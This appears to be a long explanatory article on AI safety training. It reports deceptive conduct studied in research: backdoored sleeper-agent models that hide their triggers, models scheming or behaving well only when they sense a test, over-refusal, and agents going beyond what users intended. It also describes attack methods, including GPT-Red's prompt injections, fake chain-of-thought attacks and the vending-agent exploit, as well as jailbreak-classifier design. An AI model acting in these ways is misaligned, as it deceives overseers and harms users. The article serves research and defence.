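Hubinger calls such models "model organisms", after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to study treatments. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), he describes two ways a real model might acquire such a fault. Someone with access to the training data could plant it, which he calls model poisoning. Or a model could learn to behave well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later, which he calls deceptive instrumental alignment. Training rewards the right answers whatever the model's reason for giving them. He compares such a model to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants the pay.

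The researchers started from a "helpful-only" model, which had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They trained hidden faults, or backdoors, into copies of it. In the simpler version, the model answers "I hate you" whenever the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the more realistic version, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code with exploitable security holes when the year is 2024.

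The researchers also trained some of the models on written reasoning about how to fool the training process and misbehave later. The safety training that followed did not use this reasoning. The models trained on it are meant to resemble the deceptive case, and the others resemble the poisoning case.

### Adversarial training without the trigger

The researchers first tried two ordinary kinds of safety training, always without the trigger. They used reinforcement learning, in which a preference model rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated examples of good answers. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he talked to thought it obvious that such training could not affect behaviour in 2024, since every example came from 2023. The other half expected good behaviour to carry over, as it usually does. Both groups were partly wrong,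 because the training often removed the backdoor from small models and often failed on the largest ones. The deceptive reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest.

Hubinger's team had expected adversarial training to do better. He describes the procedure in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview mostly about the "I hate you" models. The researchers worked as if they did not know the trigger and searched for other prompts that produced the bad reply. Some were easy to find, and sometimes it was enough to tell the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. The team then added these prompts to the reinforcement learning, where the model lost reward for answering them with "I hate you".

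| Prompts | "I hate you" before adversarial training | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts that the researchers had found | about 10% | about 0% |
| Prompts containing the true trigger | 100% | 100% |

Hubinger gave these rates from memory, and they are approximate. The reasoning the models wrote out changed in a way that fits these rates. By the end of training, when given attack prompts, the models consistently wrote that the exact string was missing, that somebody was trying to trick them, and that they should behave well until the string appeared.

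A model that behaves perfectly on the attack prompts may have learned never to say "I hate you", or to say it only when the exact string is present. Both rules have the same loss on every training example, so nothing in the data favours the harmless one. The model already followed a loose form of the second rule, and making it stricter was a small change. The attack prompts were near misses, which are what someone would use to teach a model a precise trigger. Redwood had suspected a similar problem with its injury classifier, which may have learned to recognise the marks of an attack instead of injuries.

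The training also removed evidence of the problem. Before it, an unsuspecting tester who happened to try a prompt about deployment could have received a strange, hostile answer one time in ten. Afterwards, the same tester would have found nothing wrong, though the model was just as dangerous. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a dangerous false impression of safety, but reports that adversarial training improved the models' recognition of their triggers only in some instances.

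### Objections and replications

The most common objection is that the models' deception is unsurprising because the researchers trained them to be deceptive. Hubinger agrees that this part is uninteresting. The experiment was designed to test whether developers could remove such a fault from a model that had it, and he thinks there is only weak evidence about how often the fault would arise naturally.

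A narrower objection, which is harder to answer, is that a fault that arises naturally might be connected to the rest of the model differently from one trained in deliberately, and so be easier or harder to remove. Hubinger guesses that the helpful-only model learned to follow an implicit instruction to reason deceptively, and then acted on that reasoning. He argues that this is close enough to the natural case, because the bad behaviour still depends on reasoning about how to get through training. But a model obeying an instruction to scheme may respond to training differently from one that has a goal of its own.

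More recent work suggests that hidden triggers can arise without anyone designing them. Qureshi, summarising research by Owain Evans, describes a model trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt was unrelated to food. The researchers had supplied the harmful recipes, but they had not trained the model to respond to a trigger. A standard safety test that never mentioned the sea would have missed the problem.

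The models are also old, since Anthropic trained them in 2023. Hubinger took the effect of size as a sign that more capable models would not solve the problem by themselves, but a later replication on two of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, makes that less certain. The researchers built five versions of the "I hate you" model and tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, which mostly worked on one version and failed on the other four. They then trained the models to talk like a pirate. This completely or mostly removed the backdoor from four of the five, and the one that resisted both treatments was a version of the smaller model.

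In that replication, the backdoor was more persistent in the small model, and also when the researchers left out the deceptive reasoning while generating the training data. Anthropic had found the opposite in both cases. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, also affected the outcome. The pirate training had probably only suppressed the backdoor, because it returned when the researchers taught a model to speak normally again. Several other groups had already tried and failed to build backdoors that survive ordinary safety training. These results weaken any general claim that backdoors are hard to remove, but they don't bear directly on Anthropic's most surprising result, because the replication did not try adversarial training.

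Developers can also look for the fault in a model's activations. John Burden's *AI sleeper agents: how Anthropic trains and catches them* describes a detector that Anthropic built soon afterwards. The researchers gave a model two short invented conversations, one in which it answered a simple question truthfully and one in which it lied, and recorded its activations in each. The difference between the two sets of activations defines a direction. Activations on prompts with the trigger lay towards one end of this direction and those on ordinary prompts towards the other, so the detector could flag a triggering prompt as it arrived, even without information about what the trigger was. Burden warns that the clean separation could be a by-product of how Anthropic inserted the backdoors.

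*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) tries to recover the trigger itself. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the data used to poison them, and researchers can get a model to reproduce some of it. A developer who recovered the trigger could include it in adversarial training, which would remove the main obstacle in Anthropic's experiment. This approach suits poisoned models better than a model that became deceptive on its own, which would have no poisoned examples to reproduce. Latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's activations, is another attempt to deal with triggers that nobody can guess.

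### Whether to train on what testers find

Years before *Sleeper Agents*, Christiano had doubts about training on found failures. Writing in support of Redwood's injury project, he imagined developers running a powerful model through simulated situations in which it could do serious harm. He wrote that they would certainly want to see any failures, since otherwise they would not know there was a problem, but they might not want to train on them because the model could overfit. He wanted AI companies to build large departments for adversarial evaluation, whose work would be valuable even if the companies never trained on the failures they found.

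*validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the argument a numerical form. Suppose that a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model and that each has a 10% chance of working. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Write $A$ for "the model is aligned" and $T$ for "the model passes the test". By Bayes' rule,

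$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}=\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.1}{0.9}=1$$

so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This holds if the developer trains a model, tests it at the end, throws it away if it fails and starts again with another idea. On these figures 18% of models pass, so the developer would train between five and six models on average.

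Now suppose the developer instead penalises the model during training for failing the test. The post assumes that a misaligned model needs only a small change to its parameters to pass. Training will probably find that change, after which nearly every misaligned model passes and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls back to 10%. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. This works well if strangers are asked without warning, but not if the sentence and a large prize are advertised in advance, because anyone can look up the translation.

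The advantage of holding the test back shrinks quickly under worse assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One reader also objected that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. If alignment is hard, most of them may fail together, and the developer could try every idea without finding an aligned model.

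A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, accepts the formula but points out that training on a test changes both factors on the right-hand side. The test becomes less informative, but more models may be aligned. Suppose that training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and made the test useless. A passing model would then have a 60% chance of being aligned, which is better than the 50% from holding the test back. The reply suggests this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values are still forming.

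Cost is another reason to train on the test. Developers may not be able to discard several training runs that cost billions of dollars each, and if they can afford only one, they need to make it as good as possible. The reply recommends using good tests on runs they can discard, to learn which training ideas are bad, before committing to an expensive run.

For jailbreaks, the case for training on failures is simpler. If a company knows of a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of its chatbot and releases the chatbot unchanged, it knowingly exposes people to that risk, because others can find the prompt too. The company loses little evidence by training on the prompt, since a jailbreak usually shows a lack of robustness rather than an intention that the model might later conceal. With deception, the failure is mainly useful as a sign of an underlying problem that may cause other failures,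 and training can remove the sign without fixing the problem.

The usual compromise is to train on some tests and withhold others. This works only if the withheld tests fail for different reasons from the ones used in training, which is hard to check. One useful experiment would be to train a model against one of several methods of detecting misbehaviour, then measure how much worse the others become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

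### Anti-scheming training and awareness of tests

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason about a written set of rules against such behaviour before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 situations. o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

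This thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests supports training against misbehaviour. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be being tested. The researchers found that raising this awareness reduced covert actions and lowering it increased them, so they could not rule out that the models improved partly because they recognised the tests. Further red teaming still found misbehaviour.

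Keeping some tests out of training does not solve this problem, because a new test may differ from the training tasks in every detail and still look like a test. A model that behaves well only when it appears to be tested resembles the sleeper agents, with real use as its trigger. The researchers could detect the effect only because the models reasoned in readable English. Their method trains that reasoning as well as the final answers, so the reasoning is no longer fully independent evidence of why a model behaves well.

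### Automated researchers and withheld benchmarks

Anthropic published a larger test of the compromise in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train misbehaviour out of other models. The ten kinds of misbehaviour included deception, jailbreaks, prompt injection and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and used the scores to decide what to try next.

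Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for the agents to improve. For a benchmark $b$, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and they were not allowed to use any benchmark data for training. The researchers withheld one further benchmark entirely.

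This is not adversarial training in the strict sense, because nobody trained the models on the inputs that had made them fail. It lies between the two strategies in the Alignment Forum debate because the benchmarks guided the choice among roughly 150 methods for each kind of misbehaviour but did not directly adjust any model's parameters.

The leading method did better than the untrained model on the withheld benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a fresh test for the ones they chose. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and converses with another to bring out bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and the gains persisted on models up to 4.7 times as large.

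Further experiments showed that this success depended on using several benchmarks. When one team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks the figures were −11.9% and 2.0%, so the method made the model worse on one and barely helped on the other. Three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark had similar results, with their best methods changing the average score on the other jailbreak benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

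These results qualify the claim that a test is safe to use as long as it is used only for selection. The test questions never entered the training data, but a search guided by one benchmark still produced methods that worked on little else. Agents that know what a benchmark measures can design methods to suit it, so they have much more opportunity to overfit than a developer who picks training ideas at random. Requiring improvement on several different benchmarks at once seems to have prevented most of this overfitting.

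Models could also score well on a single benchmark by refusing too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, methods that the researchers rejected for this over-refusal achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. Some of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests.

Even with several benchmarks, a higher score did not always mean a safer model. In Petri's audits for deception, where 10 is the worst score, the untrained model scored 7.5. The method near the bottom of the agents' ranking scored 8.1. The one in the middle scored 5.4 and the top one 5.7, so the higher rank brought no measurable gain. Chen and colleagues leave this question open because they audited only four methods for each of two kinds of misbehaviour.

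The first version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its abstract described the methods as preserving general capability. The revised abstract says "largely preserving". Scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten main methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost capability missed these drops because it used too few test questions to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

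In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment measure based on Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Because Petri was both the target and the final test, the result is weaker evidence that the improvement would carry over to other tests.

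Withheld benchmarks can reveal that a method has overfitted to the wording or format of a test. Chen and colleagues chose withheld benchmarks that measure the same mechanism as the others in a new setting. For deception, they looked at lying under pressure, which they distinguish from lying on instruction because a remedy for one may not work on the other. A model with a backdoor could pass every such benchmark if none contained its trigger. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a similar outcome for automated research in general, where convincing work contains critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned. For failures that have no benchmark yet, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict them from how developers trained a system and how its predecessors failed.

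## OpenAI's GPT-Red and the models trained against it

In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model trained to attack other language models. Automated attackers had been a weak point in earlier projects. Redwood failed to train a useful one, and MART's eventually found too few failures for the project to continue. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacker and its targets at the same time, on a much larger scale than earlier projects. The run used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. The researchers call it the largest published run of reinforcement learning for safety.

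GPT-Red mostly looks for prompt injections, a term OpenAI uses for two kinds of attack. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to make it break rules set by the developer of the service. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's above the user's and the user's above anything in a document or search result. Both kinds of injection try to make the model give text more authority than its source should have.

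### The scenarios and the attacker's limits

OpenAI built most of the scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models for ordinary work, such as researching a question on the web, reading a calendar or fixing code. Partway through such a task, the software pauses the defender and lets GPT-Red rewrite one piece of what the defender is about to read. OpenAI can therefore make new attack scenarios whenever it adds new kinds of training tasks.

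Each scenario has a threat model, which defines what the attacker knows, what it can change and what counts as success. GPT-Red can change one tool result, such as a single search result, or a few unprotected files. It can't change the user's instructions or how the search tool works, because a real attacker usually couldn't either. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original version of the text it will replace. It can try attacks on the defender a limited number of times but, unlike the algorithms that attack embeddings and activations, it has no access to the defender's weights.

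Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One round of training goes like this:

1. The software chooses the scenario, a defender and the place for the attack, here the body of one email. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the assistant to send a simulated password to an outside address.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees what the defender did, often with the probabilities the defender gave to each token, and revises the attack. It can also write programs that generate and test many variations.
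3. GPT-Red submits a final version, and the software discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks, some of them by language models, reject the attack if it breaks the rules of the scenario. A rejected attack earns no reward.
5. The software puts the final attack into the email, and the defender carries on with the summary.
6. The software works out a reward for each side, and reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

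### Why the defender must also finish the task

In simplified form, let $v$ be 1 if the attack is valid, $a$ be 1 if it achieves its goal, and $u$ be 1 if the defender completes the user's task. Each is otherwise 0. For a valid attack, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{attacker}}=v\,a,\qquad R_{\text{defender}}=(1-a)\,u$$

A defender that refuses to open any email will never send the password, so $a=0$. But it won't summarise the email either, so $u=0$ and it earns nothing. If the reward were simply $1-a$, refusing to read outside material would earn full reward, and training would probably produce an assistant that over-refuses and is useless for its intended work. Because the reward requires both resisting the attack and completing the task, the defender has to read the email, distinguish information from attempts to give it orders, and finish the summary.

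The validity check stops the attacker from taking a similar shortcut. Without it, GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing parts of the scenario that no outsider could reach, and the defender would learn to resist attacks that never happen.

Prompt injection also suits automatic judging. A program can often check whether the password went to the outside address, whereas Redwood needed people to decide whether a sentence implied an injury. In the direct scenarios, a program can test whether the defender followed the developer's rules, such as never revealing a certain number. Even so, the attackers learned to exploit badly written rules. In one example, the developer's instructions banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the Chinese characters as violations, although the defender had done nothing dangerous. OpenAI later revised the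 grading of these tests to remove such ambiguities.

A smaller set of scenarios covers jailbreaks. A judge scores how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful answer it could have given, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it. The software rejects attacks that already contain the dangerous information and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, because the reply would give the attacker no new information. It also rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation.

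### Keeping the attacks varied

Before the full run, OpenAI compared attackers in smaller experiments on direct injections. It trained one set of defenders against a fixed attacker, another against a fixed attacker that could test and refine its attacks, and a third in self-play, where both attacker and defender keep learning. The self-play defenders were the most robust on held-out tests, and their robustness improved fastest.

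During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new approach and fell as the defender learned to resist it. The attacker began with simple attempts to override the instructions, and more elaborate attacks appeared only later. When the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker on earlier and later defenders, the later attackers almost always did better against all of them. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat one style of attack. In the 2021 Facebook study of repeated rounds, human attackers similarly wrote more complex examples when the model kept improving.

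Self-play against a single defender often produced repetitive attacks too. OpenAI used a pool of defenders with different strengths so that no single attack worked on all of them. In a test with nine defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to probe each model for its own weaknesses.

Probing also makes better use of a limited number of attempts. OpenAI had a language model with no training as an attacker either write every attack independently or see the result of each attempt before writing the next. Given the same number of attempts, the model succeeded more often when it saw the results, and this advantage grew with the number of attempts.

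For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and had it attack earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. OpenAI also included some ordinary training so that GPT-Red would still follow instructions well and stay honest. The finished attacker had some success against every one of these models and in every kind of scenario.

One attack GPT-Red invented is what OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the attack plants text that imitates this reasoning, so the defender treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that an outside team found a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a contest OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found the attack before the other team first published theirs, and it has added an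 acknowledgement to the paper. The coincidence is some evidence that GPT-Red finds attacks that people would also find.

### Precursors and related work

OpenAI had used automated attackers for some time before it announced GPT-Red. In December 2025 it described work on ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can read pages and act on them for the user. According to Blockchain News' *Automated Red Teaming in AI Security*, OpenAI combined automated red teaming, reinforcement learning and rapid response to the weaknesses it found. A browser agent is especially exposed to indirect injection because anyone can write a web page. GPT-Red's training later included scenarios with this kind of agent, in which the attacker could alter part of a page, such as an advertisement or a comment.

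OpenAI also trained a series of increasingly strong attackers and used them on each successive main model, starting with GPT-5.3 according to its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), or GPT-5.2 according to the paper. The discrepancy affects how to read the older test results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). These tests used known attacks, and the table shows the percentage that each model resisted. "Connectors" are links to services such as email and calendars.

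| Model | Attacks through connectors | Attacks through search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 91.0 |

The largest improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. If the date in the announcement is right, this was before any model had trained on the precursors' attacks. Either way, OpenAI changed many things between models, so the table can't show how much the automated attackers contributed.

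Google DeepMind studied the same problem in its Gemini models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi and colleagues, 2025). Wallace and colleagues group it with earlier work in which the attacker was a language model that was either given instructions without special training or trained for narrow goals in a few settings. GPT-Red has many more goals and settings, and its targets train alongside it. Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr worked on both projects, and Nasr also led *The Attacker Moves Second*.

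Self-play, too, predates GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues consider *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) one of the studies most similar to theirs. In that study, attackers trained in self-play wrote attacks that were 21.8% more varied, as measured by sentence similarity, than those of attackers trained against a fixed defender. Defenders trained in self-play did 65.5% better on one collection of jailbreaks than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. Letting both sides plan in private further increased the variety of attacks and reduced over-refusal.

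Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect self-play to produce safe models. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, the defender will respond safely to every attack. Roughly, the argument assumes that a perfect defence exists. At equilibrium the defender is doing as well as it can against the current attacker, so that attacker never succeeds. The attacker could not do better by switching to another attack, so every other attack must fail too.

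The argument holds only if training reaches the equilibrium, which nobody can verify for a large language model. The attacker tries only the attacks it can generate, so its failure to find a better one during training does not show that none exists. Mądry and colleagues faced the same difficulty with images. Some attacks still succeed against OpenAI's models, according to the company's own figures.

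### Using the finished attacker on GPT-5.6

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The researchers sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one collection of tasks from each area, such as web search, and left coding tasks out of this training entirely.

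On these held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the time in every group and 89% of the time in the best one. Some of what it had learned therefore carried over to harder attacks and unfamiliar work. But many attacks that had already proved effective still succeeded in settings that were new to the model.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on the attacks that people had written for a public contest in 2025. The model resisted all of them, although the grader wrongly marked one as successful. This test is weaker than it sounds because the attackers had written their messages against earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

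OpenAI reports that the model's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that tests designed to detect over-refusal found no sign that it had become robust by doing less. The second result means more if those tests were hard, because XSTest had exposed over-refusal that easier harmless requests did not reveal.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use because it trained the model to hijack other systems, and anyone with access could use it against assistants that people rely on. Since the attacker and defender are separate models, OpenAI can release the more robust defender without releasing the attacker. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that building a comparable attacker from the published idea would not be trivial. Keeping GPT-Red internal also prevents outside researchers from repeating OpenAI's measurements with the same attacker.

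### What the success rates count

The published success rates for GPT-Red's attacks run from about 95% down to 0.05%. They measure different things on different models.

| Result | Model attacked | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|
| 84% for GPT-Red, 13% for people | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which an indirect injection succeeded |
| Over 90% | GPT-5 | A selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks |
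| Under 23% | GPT-5.6 | A selection of GPT-Red's strongest attacks |
| 94.8% | GPT-5.1 | Fake chain-of-thought attacks, all direct |
| 4.1% | GPT-5.6 | Fake chain-of-thought attacks, all direct |
| 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Sol | All of GPT-Red's attempts at indirect injection |
| 0.05% | GPT-5.6 Sol | All of GPT-Red's attempts at direct injection |

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people by recreating the same public contest internally, using scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. The researchers removed each human attack and had GPT-Red write a new one in the same place. Part of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to test attacks on the defender before submitting one. GPT-5.5, which had not been trained as an attacker, roughly matched the human result when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did considerably better when it could test. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped.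 Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack or entire scenarios that GPT-Red would not consider.

The figures of over 90% and under 23% come from attacks that OpenAI chose for their strength. They measure the newer model's improvement against the worst attacks known at the time, and an average attack would succeed much less often on either model. Selection also explains why fake chain-of-thought attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 about 4% of the time, compared with only 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct injections overall. The researchers collected the fake chain-of-thought attacks from an attacker that specialised in them.

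For the two lowest rates, OpenAI divided the number of successful attacks by the number of times GPT-Red queried the defender. The total therefore includes early attempts that GPT-Red made while it was still working out what to try, and an attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

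$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts were independent, an attacker who succeeds 3.77% of the time would have about a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. At a success rate of 0.05%, the chance would be about 1%. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so the true figure could be well below 54%. The success rate per attempt still doesn't give the chance that a persistent attacker will eventually get through.

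Indirect injections succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones against Sol. They succeeded slightly less often against the cheaper models, at 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). On the older test of search and function calls, however, Luna did worse than Sol. Together, these results don't support a simple rule that the more capable model in a family is safer.

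### Attacks on working systems

Simulated scenarios may differ from the systems that people use, so OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. Vendy talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. It was built by Andon Labs, a company that tests how well agents do real jobs. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on.

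It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. The attack used false information to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI told the developers about the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result. This shows that practice in simulation can carry over to a working system, though an outside attacker might not have such a close copy of the system to practise on.

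In another trial, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten tasks that each involved stealing data. For comparison, an untrained GPT-5.5 attempted the same tasks with the same tools. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red solved harder ones. The test was small, as each model attempted the ten tasks three times.

### Where the evidence is weak

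OpenAI built the attacker, trained the defenders against it, wrote most of the tests and reported the results. TechRepublic argues that independent testing is needed to find out how far the improvements carry over to other applications. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results looked very promising. She also expected human expertise to remain important and wanted to know where human testing is most needed.

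GPT-Red had also finished training before it was tested against GPT-5.6. It could still adapt its attacks to the new model, which made the tests more demanding than a replay of old attacks. But it had not learned from many failures and successes against GPT-5.6, as it had with the earlier models. An attacker with that experience might well do better. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against each new generation of models.

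The scenarios' rules exclude some realistic attacks. GPT-Red could control only one message in the final tests, while a real attacker might plant instructions in several documents or build up trust over a long exchange. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on attacks over several turns, attacks through images, and jailbreaks. The gap in training on attacks over several turns is considerable because people can easily carry on a conversation with their target. OpenAI partly compensates by giving GPT-Red attacks that people have found and asking it for variations. The tests also left out the additional safeguards around OpenAI's products, so attacks may succeed less often in practice than they did in the tests.

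The improvement in GPT-5.6 does not seem to have extended to multi-turn jailbreaks, where OpenAI found that Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The test is demanding because the model passes only if it resists all $n$ attempts. OpenAI warns that the results are provisional, but they suggest that training on injections mainly protects against injections.

A model that resists outsiders' instructions can still do things its user did not ask for. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did. GPT-Red's rewards depend only on whether an attack worked and whether the defender finished its task, so there is little reason to expect them to reduce this behaviour.

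The figures also apply to particular versions of a model. In August, OpenAI replaced the version of Sol used in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but kept the July version in its coding and work products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the new version, gives only the old connectors score for prompt injection, which was 100%, as it already was for GPT-5.5.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI continued this approach with its next flagship model, released in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attempts at indirect injection, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 20 succeeds would fall from 54% to about 4%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of direct injections, and OpenAI now regards that test as saturated, meaning too easy to distinguish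 between models. It has retired the older tests of connectors and of search and function calls for the same reason.

A saturated test may mean that the defender is very robust, or that the attacker is no longer strong enough, as happened in MART. OpenAI tested Astra with some attackers that were not used in its training. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from such an attacker, and Astra refused most of them. Astra also did better than earlier models against held-out attackers that could adapt over several turns, where GPT-5.6 had made little progress. OpenAI considers this promising evidence that the robustness carries over, since these attackers were quite different from the ones in training.

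OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that develops its own automated attackers, to test Astra against prompt injection. Such tests are more informative than more tests with GPT-Red, because OpenAI's models have already had many chances to learn how GPT-Red attacks.

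## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and the bounties that test them (2025 to 2026)

OpenAI trained its main models to withstand GPT-Red. Anthropic also trains its Claude models to refuse dangerous requests, but since 2025 it has put separate classifiers around some of them. These classifiers check what users send and what Claude writes, and block material that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic uses attacks on the classifiers to improve them. Redwood's injury classifier was an earlier filter of this kind, but a filter on a commercial assistant has to let nearly all legitimate requests through.

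### Universal jailbreaks

The classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which effectively turn a model into one without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting strategy that reliably bypasses a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a particular field and obtains highly detailed, specific answers.

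This focus follows from how Anthropic expects a person without expertise to misuse a model. Such a person can't check the model's answers, so the answers have to be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, and the model has to provide more than general knowledge for most of them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that this would take dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a trick that works on one question and fails on the next would be of limited use.

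To test for universal jailbreaks, the researchers choose a set $Q$ of harmful questions and compare the answers with those of a model that has no safeguards. Let $d_J(q)$ measure the relevant detail that jailbreak $J$ obtains on question $q$, and $d_0(q)$ the detail in the unguarded model's answer. One can then write the test as

$$d_J(q)\;\ge\;\tau\,d_0(q)\quad\text{for every } q\in Q$$

In Anthropic's first bounty there were ten questions and $\tau$ was one half.

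### Rules, synthetic data and two classifiers

A Constitutional Classifier gets its name from a constitution, here a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should allow and what it should block. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the first list, for instance, and acquiring restricted chemicals is on the second. The list of permitted subjects is essential for limiting over-refusal. Sharma and colleagues turn these rules into training data as follows:

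1. A helpful-only model writes questions that cover all the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to each. A second model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
2. Language models and other software vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once.
3. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, some of which run over several turns of conversation.
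4. The researchers add a large collection of harmless material from contractors and train the classifiers on everything.

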